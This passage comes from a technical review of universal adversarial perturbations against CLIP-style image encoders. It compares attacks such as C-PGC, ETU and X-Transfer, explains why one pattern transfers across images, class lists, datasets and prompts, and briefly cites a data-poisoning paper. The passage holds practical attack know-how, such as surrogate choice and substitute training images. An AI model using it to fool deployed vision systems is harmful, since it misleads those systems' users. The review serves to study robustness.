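Image captioning is a cleaner test of the image pattern, because the captioning model receives no text that the attacker could alter. Zhang and colleagues optimised each attack on the same ViT-B/16 and applied it to BLIP, a model that writes captions. They graded the captions with CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people:

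| Attack | CIDEr score | Fall from the clean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131.4 | |
| C-PGC | 117.3 | 10.7% |
| ETU | 114.8 | 12.6% |
| HRA | 106.6 | 18.9% |

C-PGC no longer outperforms ETU. With the word included, C-PGC beat ETU by an average of 15 points in Zhang and colleagues' retrieval test on the four CLIP encoders in the earlier table.

However, rival papers can report very different results for the same attack. When Fang and colleagues optimised C-PGC on ALBEF, another model that matches images with texts, it lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 92.5. When Zhang and colleagues tested C-PGC with the same surrogate, victim and measure, it lowered the score only to 112.7. The training images may explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained on Flickr30K and tested on MSCOCO, while Fang and colleagues probably used MSCOCO for both.

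The papers that introduce C-PGC and HRA don't report zero-shot classification results. Fang and colleagues test retrieval, captioning, visual grounding (finding the part of an image that a phrase describes) and visual entailment (deciding whether a sentence follows from an image). Zhang and colleagues test the first three. The abstract of ARG-Attack claims a clear advantage on unseen models across "multiple vision-language models and tasks", but it gives no figures and doesn't specify the tasks. The claim is weak evidence about zero-shot classifiers until someone tests ARG-Attack on written class names.

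### The same patterns on zero-shot classification

Huang and colleagues tested C-PGC and ETU on zero-shot classification, along with patterns that other researchers had made for ordinary image classifiers. The earliest of these, GD-UAP (Mopuri and colleagues, 2018), has an objective that needs no training data. TRM-UAP (2023) attacks a single ImageNet classifier, while Meta-UAP (2024) attacks three at once (DenseNet121, VGG16 and ResNet50). None of these three methods involves CLIP or a text encoder.

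The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each attack removed, averaged over nine CLIP encoders. For C-PGC, ETU and Meta-UAP, it shows the version with the highest average.

| Dataset | C-PGC | ETU | Plain objective | Meta-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 70.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.9% | 86.5% | 88.3% | 93.4% |
| Food | 51.3% | 47.1% | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 70.2% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
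| ImageNet | 40.4% | 34.1% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 38.1% | 31.1% | 26.3% | 28.5% |
| STL10 | 28.2% | 27.5% | 19.2% | 25.9% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 37.9% | 31.0% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Average | 51.6% | 49.8% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

TRM-UAP's better version averaged 42.0% and GD-UAP's 40.7%. Meta-UAP was trained without any CLIP model, yet its better version scored 50.8%, less than one point behind the best attack designed for CLIP. That version attacks the three classifiers together without meta-learning. The version that uses meta-learning scored 46.6%.

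Specialised losses show little advantage even on the task they were designed for. In the same comparison, with only the images perturbed, C-PGC removed 43.8% of CLIP's success at finding the right MSCOCO caption, compared with 42.5% for Meta-UAP, 42.3% for the plain objective and 40.2% for ETU.

C-PGC beats the plain objective by 9 to 12 points on ImageNet, Stanford Cars, STL10 and SUN397, but loses to it by 5 to 9 points on the two CIFAR datasets. CIFAR pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, so CLIP receives a blurry enlargement with a sharp pattern on top, and perhaps almost any strong texture does well there. Without the CIFAR datasets and the traffic signs, C-PGC averages 39.2%, ETU 34.2%, Meta-UAP 31.9% and the plain objective 30.8%. This is a good reason to prefer C-PGC for attacking a classifier of ordinary photographs, even though it is no better on average across all the datasets.

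### How much of the difference comes from the loss?

Huang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since their own attack, X-Transfer, uses the plain objective and looks stronger against weak competitors. But there is some evidence that they treated the competing attacks fairly. They took the competing patterns from official repositories or generated them with official code, and they thank Peng-Fei Zhang, ETU's first author, for supplying the ETU patterns.

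The bigger problem is that the attacks differ in much more than their losses. The best versions of C-PGC and ETU used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, while the plain attack apparently used a ViT-L/14 trained by another group. Five of the nine victims are also OpenAI models trained on the same data, so the surrogate for C-PGC and ETU was closely related to most of the victims.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is one of the nine encoders. Huang and colleagues leave it out when they show C-PGC's and ETU's results encoder by encoder, but it is unclear whether they also left it out of the averages. If the averages include it, and C-PGC removed 90% of the accuracy of this encoder, its own surrogate, then C-PGC's average over the other eight would be (9 × 51.6 − 90)/8, or 46.8%, which is below the plain objective's 48.4%.

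The training images also differ. C-PGC was trained on 30,000 photographs used 40 times each, or 1.2 million in all, and the plain attack was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs used once each. The totals are similar, but ImageNet is far more varied. As described earlier, X-Transfer did 3.8 points worse when trained on MSCOCO instead of ImageNet, a larger difference than the 3.2 points between C-PGC and the plain objective. This suggests that the plain attack had the better training set. Its training photographs were also the same kind as those in the ImageNet test, yet C-PGC beat it there by 9 points.

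C-PGC and ETU are a better-matched pair because both used the same surrogate and Flickr30K. C-PGC is ahead by 6 to 7 points on ImageNet, Stanford Cars and SUN397, so its design seems to help on ordinary photographs. The gain could come from the contrastive loss, the generator or the resized copies of each image, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of removing the contrastive loss in retrieval, with ALBEF as the surrogate. The success rate fell from 90.1% to 76.5% on ALBEF itself and from 54.4% to 46.1% on the convolutional CLIP encoder. It barely changed on the CLIP vision transformer (43.1% against 43.0%), but this doesn't clearly show that the loss is unnecessary there, because every run also changed a word in the text. In HRA's tests, changing a word alone succeeded about 40% of the time on most CLIP encoders, so the changed word may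 account for most of the 43%.

The choice of false captions mattered more for ALBEF than for CLIP. When Fang and colleagues chose them at random instead of using the farthest ones, the attack's success rate on ALBEF fell to 61.9%, lower than with no contrastive loss. The same change lowered the rate by less than three points on either CLIP encoder.

Huang and colleagues' most direct test of a specialised loss put ETU's loss into X-Transfer, which chooses among 16 surrogate encoders as it runs. ETU removed 49.8% of accuracy with its single surrogate and 48.2% with the pool of 16. Using the pool raised the plain objective's figure from 48.4% to 69.2%.

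This is stronger evidence than the close averages, because both losses were used with the same 16 encoders. However, the pool contains no OpenAI model, and ETU lost its head start when it moved to the pool. That loss could hide part of a gain, but probably not one of 20 points. If ETU's KL term behaves almost like a cosine, the result is also odd, and the problem must lie in ETU's other components or in how they combine with the pool. The result covers only ETU, and nobody seems to have tried C-PGC's contrastive loss with 16 surrogates.

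A conclusive test would hold the surrogate, images, budget and optimiser fixed and change only the loss. On present evidence, a specialised loss adds a few points to the attack's effect on average, and perhaps up to ten on ordinary photographs, but one like C-PGC's requires the attacker to collect captions. The choice of surrogate matters far more. Trained on the same photographs, C-PGC removed 51.6% of accuracy with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and only 24.3% with OpenAI's ResNet101.

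## Why does one pattern work on most images and most class lists?

Researchers have two main explanations, both developed on ImageNet classifiers rather than on CLIP. In the shared-direction account, different images are vulnerable to changes in similar directions, so one well-chosen change moves most of them across a decision boundary. In the dominant-feature account, the network responds to the pattern as if it were an object, and more strongly than to the photograph underneath.

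The two accounts are compatible, and in CLIP either could mean that the pattern shifts the embeddings of most images in a similar way. The gaps between class names are so small that such a shift would often change the predicted class, whatever the list. But nobody seems to have measured this shift directly, so the evidence that it happens in CLIP is indirect.

### Shared directions out of a class

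Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet images, ten times the length of their universal perturbation. They argue that if the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as long as random noise.

To find out which way the boundaries faced, they computed the shortest change $r(x)$ that alters CaffeNet's label for each validation image $x$. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses. They scaled each vector to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

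$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

The singular values of $N$ measure how strongly the columns line up along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, so all the columns are parallel and only one singular value is above zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell faster than those of randomly drawn columns, so the shortest perturbations that move images across a decision boundary lie mostly in the span of a fairly small set of directions.

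Simple geometry helps explain why a random vector built from the 100 strongest directions changed as many as 38% of labels. Noise has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest change that alters a label, where $d$ is the number of values in an image, about 150,000. Noise typically needs a length of about 20,000, so the typical shortest change is about 20,000/387, or 52. A random vector of length 2,000 typically moves an image 200 units along any one direction if it is confined to the 100 dimensions, but only about 5 if it is spread over the full space. If the boundaries were flat and every shortest change lay within the 100 dimensions, about 40% of images would cross a boundary. Most of the others would keep their labels because the vector pointed away from their nearest boundary. An optimised pattern does much better because its direction is chosen to change as many labels as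 possible.

A space of 100 dimensions can also contain many different patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet from the same photographs, shuffled into a different order each time, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1.

This account explains why labels change, but not which labels replace them. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most pointed to the same label. The researchers hypothesized, but did not test, that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

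### The pattern as the dominant feature

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020; not the group behind HRA) examined the classifier's raw scores for all 1,000 classes instead of only the top-scoring class. They ran the photograph, the pattern and their sum through the network separately, then measured how closely the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

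They first checked the method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network VGG19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. The correlations correctly identified that photograph in 96% of those cases.

Zhang and colleagues then added a universal perturbation targeted at "sea lion" to a photograph. The scores for the combined image correlated strongly with the scores for the pattern alone, and their correlation with the scores for the photograph alone was close to zero. When random noise replaced the pattern, the correlation between the scores for the combined image and those for the photograph was 0.91. They conclude that, contrary to the usual description, the pattern is the feature and the photograph is the noise.

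Two other results limit this conclusion. An untargeted pattern also outweighed the photograph, but by less, and most of the CLIP attacks described so far are untargeted. A sample-specific perturbation changed the label, but the photograph's scores remained dominant. That perturbation had little effect on the network without its photograph.

If photographs are noise, it shouldn't matter much which ones the attacker uses for optimisation. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns against GoogLeNet for eight target classes and measured the share of ImageNet test images that moved to the target. The average was 59.9% for patterns optimised on ImageNet, 59.8% on MSCOCO, 58.9% on Pascal VOC (another set of everyday scenes) and 60.0% on Places365 (a set of places). Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the optimisation needs realistic content for the pattern to override.

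Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that targeted patterns behave like objects in other ways. They cut 64 random squares of 80 × 80 pixels out of a pattern and tested each alone. The most effective squares were those in which a person could best recognise the target class. Universal patterns also kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them, whereas the effect of sample-specific perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

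Universal patterns seem to lack some of the subtler cues in perturbations made for a single image. Park and colleagues added perturbations to images, labelled each image with its perturbation's target class, and trained a new classifier on the result, so only the perturbation connected an image to its label. The new classifier reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained with sample-specific perturbations and 23.2% when trained with universal ones, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Accuracy was 57.4% when the researchers optimised each pattern on 8 images and 21.8% when they used 32. This may be because a pattern that has to work on many images can't depend on details that work only with a particular photograph.

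### One shift, two class lists

CLIP's decision boundaries are simpler than an ImageNet network's once the image has become an embedding. Suppose that a pattern adds the same vector $s$ to the embedding $u$ of every image, where $u$ and the text embeddings $t_i$ have length 1. Up to a division that is the same for every name, the score of class name $i$ becomes

$$(u+s)\cdot t_i = u\cdot t_i + s\cdot t_i .$$

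The last term doesn't depend on the image. The shift therefore gives each class name a fixed bonus or penalty, and name $j$ overtakes name $i$ when the difference between their bonuses is larger than the clean gap:

$$s\cdot(t_j-t_i) > u\cdot(t_i-t_j).$$

In this example, with invented numbers, the same shift affects a photo of a dog and a photo of a pizza. One user's class list is "dog", "pizza" and "ship", and another's is "pet", "meal" and "lighthouse".

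| Class name | Bonus | Dog photo, clean | Dog photo, shifted | Pizza photo, clean | Pizza photo, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −0.03 | **0.26** | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| pizza | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 | **0.25** | 0.23 |
| ship | +0.05 | 0.20 | **0.25** | 0.19 | **0.24** |
| | | | | | |
| pet | −0.02 | **0.24** | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| meal | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 | **0.23** | 0.22 |
| lighthouse | +0.04 | 0.19 | **0.23** | 0.19 | **0.23** |

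The top-scoring labels, in bold, change for both photographs and both lists. But if the first user deletes "ship", CLIP labels both photographs correctly again, because the scores for "dog" and "pizza" fall by nearly the same amount. A clearer picture of a dog, scoring 0.30 for "dog" and 0.20 for "ship", also keeps its correct label, because its gap of 0.10 exceeds the 0.08 difference between the bonuses. A photograph of a ship keeps its correct label by a wider margin than before.

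The attacker doesn't need to know the class names for this to work. Suppose the shift has length 1 and is perpendicular to the clean embedding, which lowers the cosine between the clean and attacked embeddings to 0.71. Suppose also that the text embeddings of any two class names have a cosine of 0.8, and that the shift points in a random direction in 512 dimensions. The bonuses would then typically differ from their average by about 0.02. The largest of ten would be about 0.03 above average, and the largest of 1,000 about 0.06. The gaps in OpenAI's two examples were 0.055 and 0.017, so even a random shift could change many predictions, more easily on a long class list.

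### What anyone has measured in CLIP

A direct test would be to subtract each image's clean embedding from its attacked one and compare the differences across images. An average cosine similarity near 1 would mean that the pattern shifts every embedding in nearly the same direction, while an average near 0 would mean that the direction varies from image to image. Huang and colleagues do not report this measurement, but they have released their patterns, so anyone with a CLIP model could make it.

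The test could also help to separate the two accounts. A shared shift moves all the image embeddings in the same way, so the embeddings of a dog photograph and a pizza photograph stay as far apart as before. If the pattern instead overrides the content of the photographs, their embeddings should move closer together, towards one point.

The closest published figures come from Fang and colleagues, who measured the distance between the embeddings of 5,000 images and their captions before and after C-PGC. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the distance in the CLIP vision transformer grew by 3.42, apparently in per cent. If the embeddings have length 1 and the cosine was initially 0.30, this increase lowers the cosine to about 0.25, a drop as large as the gap between "a diagram" and "a dog". However, C-PGC also changed a word in each caption, and a distance doesn't show whether the images moved in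 the same direction.

Two studies plotted CLIP embeddings with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to points on a page and tries to keep close neighbours together. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) reports that attacked images separated completely from clean ones and formed what looked like a single cluster at larger perturbation budgets (8/255 when the attacker had access to the model, 16/255 when it did not). *CLIPure* (2025) found separate regions for clean and attacked images in a sample of 30 from CIFAR-10. Both studies used a different perturbation for each image, so the plots suggest only that attacked images tend to end up in the same part of CLIP's embedding space. The plots can't show whether the attacks made the embeddings less spread out, because t-SNE doesn't preserve the sizes of clusters.

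An attacker can also aim for a shared shift from the start. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* computes the direction from the true concept's text embedding to the target concept's, and rewards a perturbation for moving the image embedding in that direction. The paper argues that this makes the perturbation less dependent on the input. The success of this method would not show that the plain objective finds a shared shift by itself.

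### Where the predictions land

Huang and colleagues added an X-Transfer pattern to the images of seven datasets and recorded which class names OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose. The last column compares the most frequent name's share of the predictions with the share it would have if the predictions were spread evenly over the list.

| Dataset | Names | Most frequent predictions | Top name against an even spread |
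|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ship 87.6%, airplane 8.6% | 9 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ray 99.2% | 99 times |
| Food101 | 101 | cheese plate 16.7%, grilled cheese sandwich 14.6%, cheesecake 12.4% | 17 times |
| GTSRB | 43 | snowflake (ice) warning 76.0%, stop 4.3% | 33 times |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | jay 18.0%, dust jacket 3.4%, kuvasz (a dog breed) 2.9% | 180 times |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | Bentley Arnage 2009 9.8%, Honda Odyssey 2012 8.0% | 19 times |
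| SUN397 | 397 | cheese factory 30.7%, trench 10.7%, discotheque 8.8% | 122 times |

The CIFAR-100 result looks like pure dominance, because CLIP classified almost every image as a ray. The cheese predictions are perhaps better evidence, because they appear with two unrelated sets of photographs and two separately written class lists. Three cheese dishes account for 43.7% of the predictions on Food101, and "cheese factory" is the most common prediction on SUN397. A pattern that added a fixed bonus to the scores of names containing "cheese" would produce this.

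ImageNet fits this explanation less well. Fewer than one fifth of its images are labelled "jay", and "cheeseburger" is in the class list but isn't among the top three labels. The photographs also can't be mere noise to CLIP, because the nine victim encoders keep on average over a third of their clean accuracy on ImageNet even under X-Transfer's strongest pattern at 12/255.

Still, neither kind of result shows whether the pattern drowns out the photograph. In the worked example, every photograph was labeled a ship even though the scores kept most of its original content, so predictions can concentrate on one name while the photograph still affects the scores. On a list of 1,000 names, dozens may match the pattern almost equally well, and then a faint trace of the photograph is enough to spread the predictions among them. CIFAR's blurry pictures may also exaggerate the concentration. Zhang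 and colleagues' correlation test would be more informative than the top predictions, and it could use CLIP's similarities to all 1,000 names in place of the raw scores.

Results with a universal patch on infrared photographs of people also count against the explanation that the pattern acts as a single dominant object. In the examples *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, clean images score 96% or more for "person", while the model labels patched ones as a zebra, a giraffe, an elephant or a frisbee. The paper argues that the patch moves images away from "person" and does not have to imitate anything else.

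### What the patterns look like

Many of X-Transfer's untargeted patterns resemble buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering. Huang and colleagues did not expect this. Earlier research had generally found no recognisable content in untargeted patterns, although targeted ones often look like their targets. Zhang and colleagues' targeted patterns, for example, contained shapes like sea lions. As the pool of surrogate encoders grows, the buildings become clearer and the attack succeeds more often, but this doesn't show that the buildings cause the success.

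Huang and colleagues conclude that people and CLIP see different things in the patterns, because the predicted names rarely have anything to do with buildings. Their own examples suggest more overlap. LLaVA-7B described a perturbed photograph of a river and mountains as "a book cover with a picture of a river and a building". Two other chatbots, MiniGPT4 and BLIP2, also reported book or album covers, sometimes with garbled titles. The second most frequent prediction on ImageNet, "dust jacket", is the paper cover of a book, and another predicted name, cheese factory, is a type of building.

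The river in LLaVA-7B's caption came from the photograph. In another example, the target text described a great white shark flying over a bridge, the photograph showed a city, and LLaVA-7B reported a shark flying over a city. So the encoder's output can contain information from both the photograph and the pattern. However, these are a handful of selected examples, and chatbots usually receive more detail from the encoder than the single embedding that a zero-shot classifier uses.

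Huang and colleagues suspected that the buildings came from the surrogate encoders' training images. To test this, they ran X-Transfer with four CLIP encoders that other developers had fine-tuned on RSICD, a collection of captioned aerial and satellite images. The resulting patterns looked like remote-sensing images whether the surrogate dataset was ImageNet or RSICD, so their appearance seems to come from the encoders rather than from the photographs used to optimise the patterns.

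The test supports the idea that training data shapes a pattern's appearance, but it relies on judging a few patterns by eye. It also doesn't explain why web images should lead to buildings. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that building-like patterns may be especially good at deceiving encoders trained on web data, and they suggest a link with CLIP's ability to blend concepts. They can't check the first idea against the training data because the publishers of the largest collections don't describe in detail what the images show. A more direct test would be to train one encoder on a set of web images and another on the same set with the buildings removed.

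## Does the perturbation carry over to new datasets and prompts?

X-Transfer's strongest perturbation lowers CLIP's accuracy on all eight datasets in its main test, removing between a little over half and nearly all of the clean accuracy. In theory, a new prompt template should make little difference to the attack, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

It is harder for a perturbation to work on a new dataset than on new photographs of the same kind, because both the images and the class names change. According to Huang and colleagues, the ETU, C-PGC and DO-UAP papers did not study this, so most of the evidence comes from X-Transfer.

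### The ceiling that guessing sets

Lucky guesses keep the success rate of an untargeted pattern below 100%, as the CIFAR examples showed earlier. To find the exact ceiling, suppose that CLIP's answer no longer depends on the image and that it gives name $k$ with probability $q_k$. If a dataset has $K$ equally common classes, the answer is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\cdot\frac{1}{K} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

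This holds whether CLIP always gives the same name or spreads its guesses over the list. If the clean accuracy is $a$, the success rate is then

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{a - 1/K}{a} = 1 - \frac{1/K}{a}.$$

If clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 90%, the ceiling on the relative drop in accuracy is 1 − 10/90, or 88.9%, because random guessing among the ten classes is still right 10% of the time. X-Transfer's strongest pattern at a budget of 12/255 achieves a drop of 87.6%, which would lower accuracy from 90% to 11.2%.

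An attack that uses each image's correct label can exceed this ceiling by steering CLIP away from the right answer. In an extreme example from *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a fine-tuned ViT-B/32 image by image on PCAM, a set of tissue slides with two classes. (This Zhang is not one of those cited earlier, but Huang also led X-Transfer.) The attack lowered accuracy from 47.89%, about chance, to 1.32%. A universal pattern that made CLIP give the same answer for every slide would instead raise accuracy to about 50%, for a success rate of about −4%.

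### Results by dataset

Huang and colleagues optimised their strongest pattern on ImageNet with a pool of 64 surrogate encoders, and tested it on the same eight datasets and nine unseen encoders as before. They don't report the clean accuracies, so the ceilings in this table are estimates based on the clean accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured for a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their results don't include GTSRB, so its clean accuracy is assumed to be 50%.

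| Dataset | Class names | Estimated ceiling | Success rate | Success rate as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | about 95% | 89.4% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.7% | 87.6% | 99% |
| Food101 | 101 | 98.7% | 80.1% | 81% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 99.6% | 65.0% | 65% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 98.8% | 64.6% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 99.9% | 63.4% | 63% |
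| STL10 | 10 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 64% |

The last column shows how much of CLIP's advantage over guessing the pattern destroys.

The estimated ceilings look about right. Huang and colleagues also made a universal patch that seems to make CLIP's predictions no better than guesses, and its success rate is within half a percentage point of the estimated ceiling on every dataset except GTSRB. The ceiling for GTSRB is harder to estimate because some of its signs are much more common than others.

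STL10 has the lowest raw success rate, but the pattern removes about the same share of CLIP's above-chance accuracy there as on ImageNet, Stanford Cars and SUN397, a little under two thirds. CLIP still does much better than guessing under the attack. If its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 67%, it still picks the right name out of 1,000 for about a quarter of the attacked photographs.

The perturbation doesn't seem to be less effective on datasets it wasn't optimised on. ImageNet is the only dataset in the table whose photographs were used for optimisation, and it has the second-lowest success rate.

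The average over all eight datasets is 75.6%, but the two CIFAR datasets and the traffic signs raise it. The other five average 66.0%, which is a better guide to what to expect on ordinary photographs.

### Why does STL10 hold up better than CIFAR-10?

CLIP would keep roughly 42% accuracy on attacked STL10 images and 11% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The ceiling can't explain this gap, because it is nearly the same for both datasets. The class names can't explain much of it either, because nine of the ten categories are the same, and the tenth is a monkey in STL10 and a frog in CIFAR-10.

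The blurriness of enlarged CIFAR pictures is a plausible explanation. STL10 pictures are 96 × 96 pixels, compared with 32 × 32 for CIFAR-10. After enlargement to 224 × 224, each 14 × 14 square that ViT-L/14 processes holds the content of only 4 original CIFAR-10 pixels but 36 original STL10 pixels, so CIFAR-10 pictures have far less real detail to counteract the pattern.

The ranking in the table fits this explanation. The traffic signs are also mostly small crops, and the pattern works best on the three datasets with the smallest pictures. Every attack that Huang and colleagues compared, including those designed for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, also did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on STL10.

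The difference also appears in attacks computed separately for each image. Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, which reduced the accuracy of their ImageNet-tuned ViT-B/32 from 88.18% to 7.62% on CIFAR-10, but only from 97.09% to 33.46% on STL10. So STL10's greater resistance probably comes from its images and not from the use of universal patterns.

However, CLIP is also more accurate on clean STL10 images than on clean CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that the correct class name usually scores higher than the others by a larger margin. A pattern would then have to move the image embedding further to change the answer. Low resolution may explain the small margins on CIFAR-10, but the two datasets also differ in how their creators chose and cropped the photographs.

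Results from a patch suggest that masking of fine detail only partly explains the differences between datasets. A patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged, yet a weaker version of Huang and colleagues' patch removed 51.5% of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 10.9% on STL10. CIFAR-10 predictions may be easy to overturn. Food101 also counts against the resolution explanation, because its photographs are large and the pattern still removes 80.1% of accuracy.

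Huang and colleagues did not test the effect of resolution. A simple way to do so would be to shrink the STL10 images to 32 × 32, enlarge them again, and add the same pattern. If the success rate rose from about 57% to nearly 88%, resolution would explain the gap; otherwise, if it barely changed, the cause would have to be something else about the images. The experiment would also need to include a measurement of accuracy on the resized images without the pattern, since shrinking alone would cause some errors.

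### Does the attacker need the victim's images?

Apparently not. The small average loss from replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, mentioned earlier, hides some variation between datasets. Huang and colleagues used the same pool of 16 surrogate encoders for both patterns. (This pool is smaller than the one behind the strongest pattern, so the success rates are lower.)

| Victim's dataset | Optimised on ImageNet | Optimised on MSCOCO | Difference |
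|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 84.9% | −1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.5% | 96.2% | −1.3 |
| Food101 | 74.8% | 69.7% | −5.1 |
| GTSRB | 89.3% | 82.4% | −6.9 |
| ImageNet | 56.0% | 53.1% | −2.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.1% | 49.7% | −2.4 |
| STL10 | 46.8% | 37.3% | −9.5 |
| SUN397 | 50.7% | 49.9% | −0.8 |
| Average | 69.2% | 65.4% | −3.8 |

Optimising the perturbation on images similar to those being attacked does not seem to give the attacker a large advantage. After the switch from ImageNet to MSCOCO, the success rate on ImageNet fell by 2.9 points, less than the average drop of 4.0 points on the other seven datasets. The largest drop was on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, so similarity may help a little.

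The perturbation carried over from ImageNet to MSCOCO in a retrieval test. When the task was to find the right caption for an MSCOCO photograph, the pattern optimised on ImageNet removed 63.7% of CLIP's success, slightly more than the 61.9% removed by the pattern optimised on MSCOCO itself.

Optimising C-PGC on MSCOCO instead of Flickr30K also made little difference. Its success rate in zero-shot classification fell by 1.6 points with OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and by 0.1 points with ResNet101.

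ImageNet's small advantage over MSCOCO could come from its larger size. MSCOCO's 2017 version has about 118,000 training photographs, so a single pass in batches of 1,024 takes about 115 steps, compared with 1,250 for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues describe a single pass for their default setting. If they did the same with MSCOCO, that perturbation was optimised for less than a tenth as many steps, and more passes might have removed the difference.

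The conclusion that the attack's ability to transfer doesn't depend on the surrogate dataset is too strong for an experiment with two collections of everyday photographs. Nobody seems to have reported success rates for a pattern optimised only on X-rays or satellite images, or compared a public collection with the victim's own images. For ordinary photographs, though, a company gains little protection by keeping its images secret, since an attacker can download an adequate substitute.

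### Why a new template should matter little

Huang and colleagues' untargeted objective doesn't use text, so training can't fit the perturbation to a particular prompt. But the victim model's prompts still determine the text embeddings, and therefore how far an image embedding can move before the predicted class changes.

Suppose that switching from "a photo of a {class}" to "a picture of a {class}" adds the same vector $p$ to the embedding of every class name. As before, $u$ is the clean image embedding, $s$ is the pattern's shift, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the embeddings of two names, here under the old template. The new gap between the two scores is

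$$(u+s)\cdot(t_i+p) - (u+s)\cdot(t_j+p) = (u+s)\cdot(t_i-t_j),$$

which is the same as the old gap. The new template changes neither the clean prediction nor the attacked one. This is only approximately true in CLIP, which rescales every text embedding to length 1.

A prompt template matters when it affects some class names differently from others. "A photo of a boxer" could describe an athlete or a dog. Adding "a type of pet" moves its text embedding towards dogs, but changes the embedding of "a photo of a beagle" much less. This could move the boxer prompt closer to the attacked image or further from it, and the pattern's objective gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

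Many users combine several templates, which is known as prompt ensembling. They compute a text embedding for each template and average them. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a paper on poisoning CLIP's training data, represents a class in this way and uses templates such as "a bad photo of a {label}", "graffiti of a {label}" and "a tattoo of the {label}". With $M$ templates, the score of class $i$ becomes, before rescaling,

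$$(u+s)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}t_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(u+s)\cdot t_i^{(m)}.$$

With an ensemble of templates, the pattern's effect on a name's score is the average of its effects under each template. If the pattern adds 0.05 to a name's similarity under one template and 0.01 under another, it adds about 0.03 under the pair. Averaging shrinks effects that depend on one template's wording but preserves those that depend on the name. Ensembling might weaken the attack slightly, but there is no obvious reason it would stop it.

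### What researchers have tested with other wording

Huang and colleagues say they used OpenAI's templates for each dataset in their targeted tests, and they probably did the same in the untargeted ones. The success rates above therefore come from several templates, but the images and class names changed along with the wording. OpenAI published more than one template for some datasets, so some of the results may already use prompt ensembling, though Huang and colleagues don't say whether they do.

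Nobody appears to have held the universal perturbation, images and class names fixed and measured how the success rate changes with paraphrased, ensembled or learned prompts. The closest evidence comes from perturbations computed separately for each image.

Zhang and colleagues attacked photographs from six ImageNet animal classes by lowering each image's similarity to a single text, "A photo of a {label}". They then measured similarity to the correct class with two other methods, CuPL and WCA. CuPL replaces the template with descriptions written by a language model, for example that a platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill. WCA compares such descriptions with separate parts of the image.

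The attack lowered every image's similarity to the original text, but only 64.8% of the images became less similar to the correct class under CuPL, and 28.6% under WCA. The rest were unchanged or became more similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks optimised on one template often overfit to its wording.

This should be a smaller problem for an attacker than it seems. X-Transfer's untargeted patterns have no prompt template to overfit to, unlike the perturbations in this experiment. WCA also crops the image into pieces, so its low figure doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. The percentages don't show how many labels changed, because a prediction depends on how similar the image is to each class description relative to the others. An image can become more similar to the right description and still be misclassified if its similarity to a wrong one rises further.

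The same paper compares two defences with 13 different templates, again using a separate perturbation for each image.

Learned prompts are a bigger change than a paraphrase, since the user replaces the template's words with a few trained vectors. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) trains the prompt so that the text embeddings line up with the embeddings of attacked images, and reports better resistance to attack without retraining the image encoder. This is a clear sign that changing the prompt can affect robustness, though the paper's abstract doesn't mention universal patterns.

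In *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024), the attacker knows the learned prompt and computes a new perturbation against it for every image. In one respect this is a harsher test than a fixed universal pattern, because the attacker can adapt to the prompt. It doesn't test whether a pattern still works when the attacker optimises it before the victim learns a prompt.

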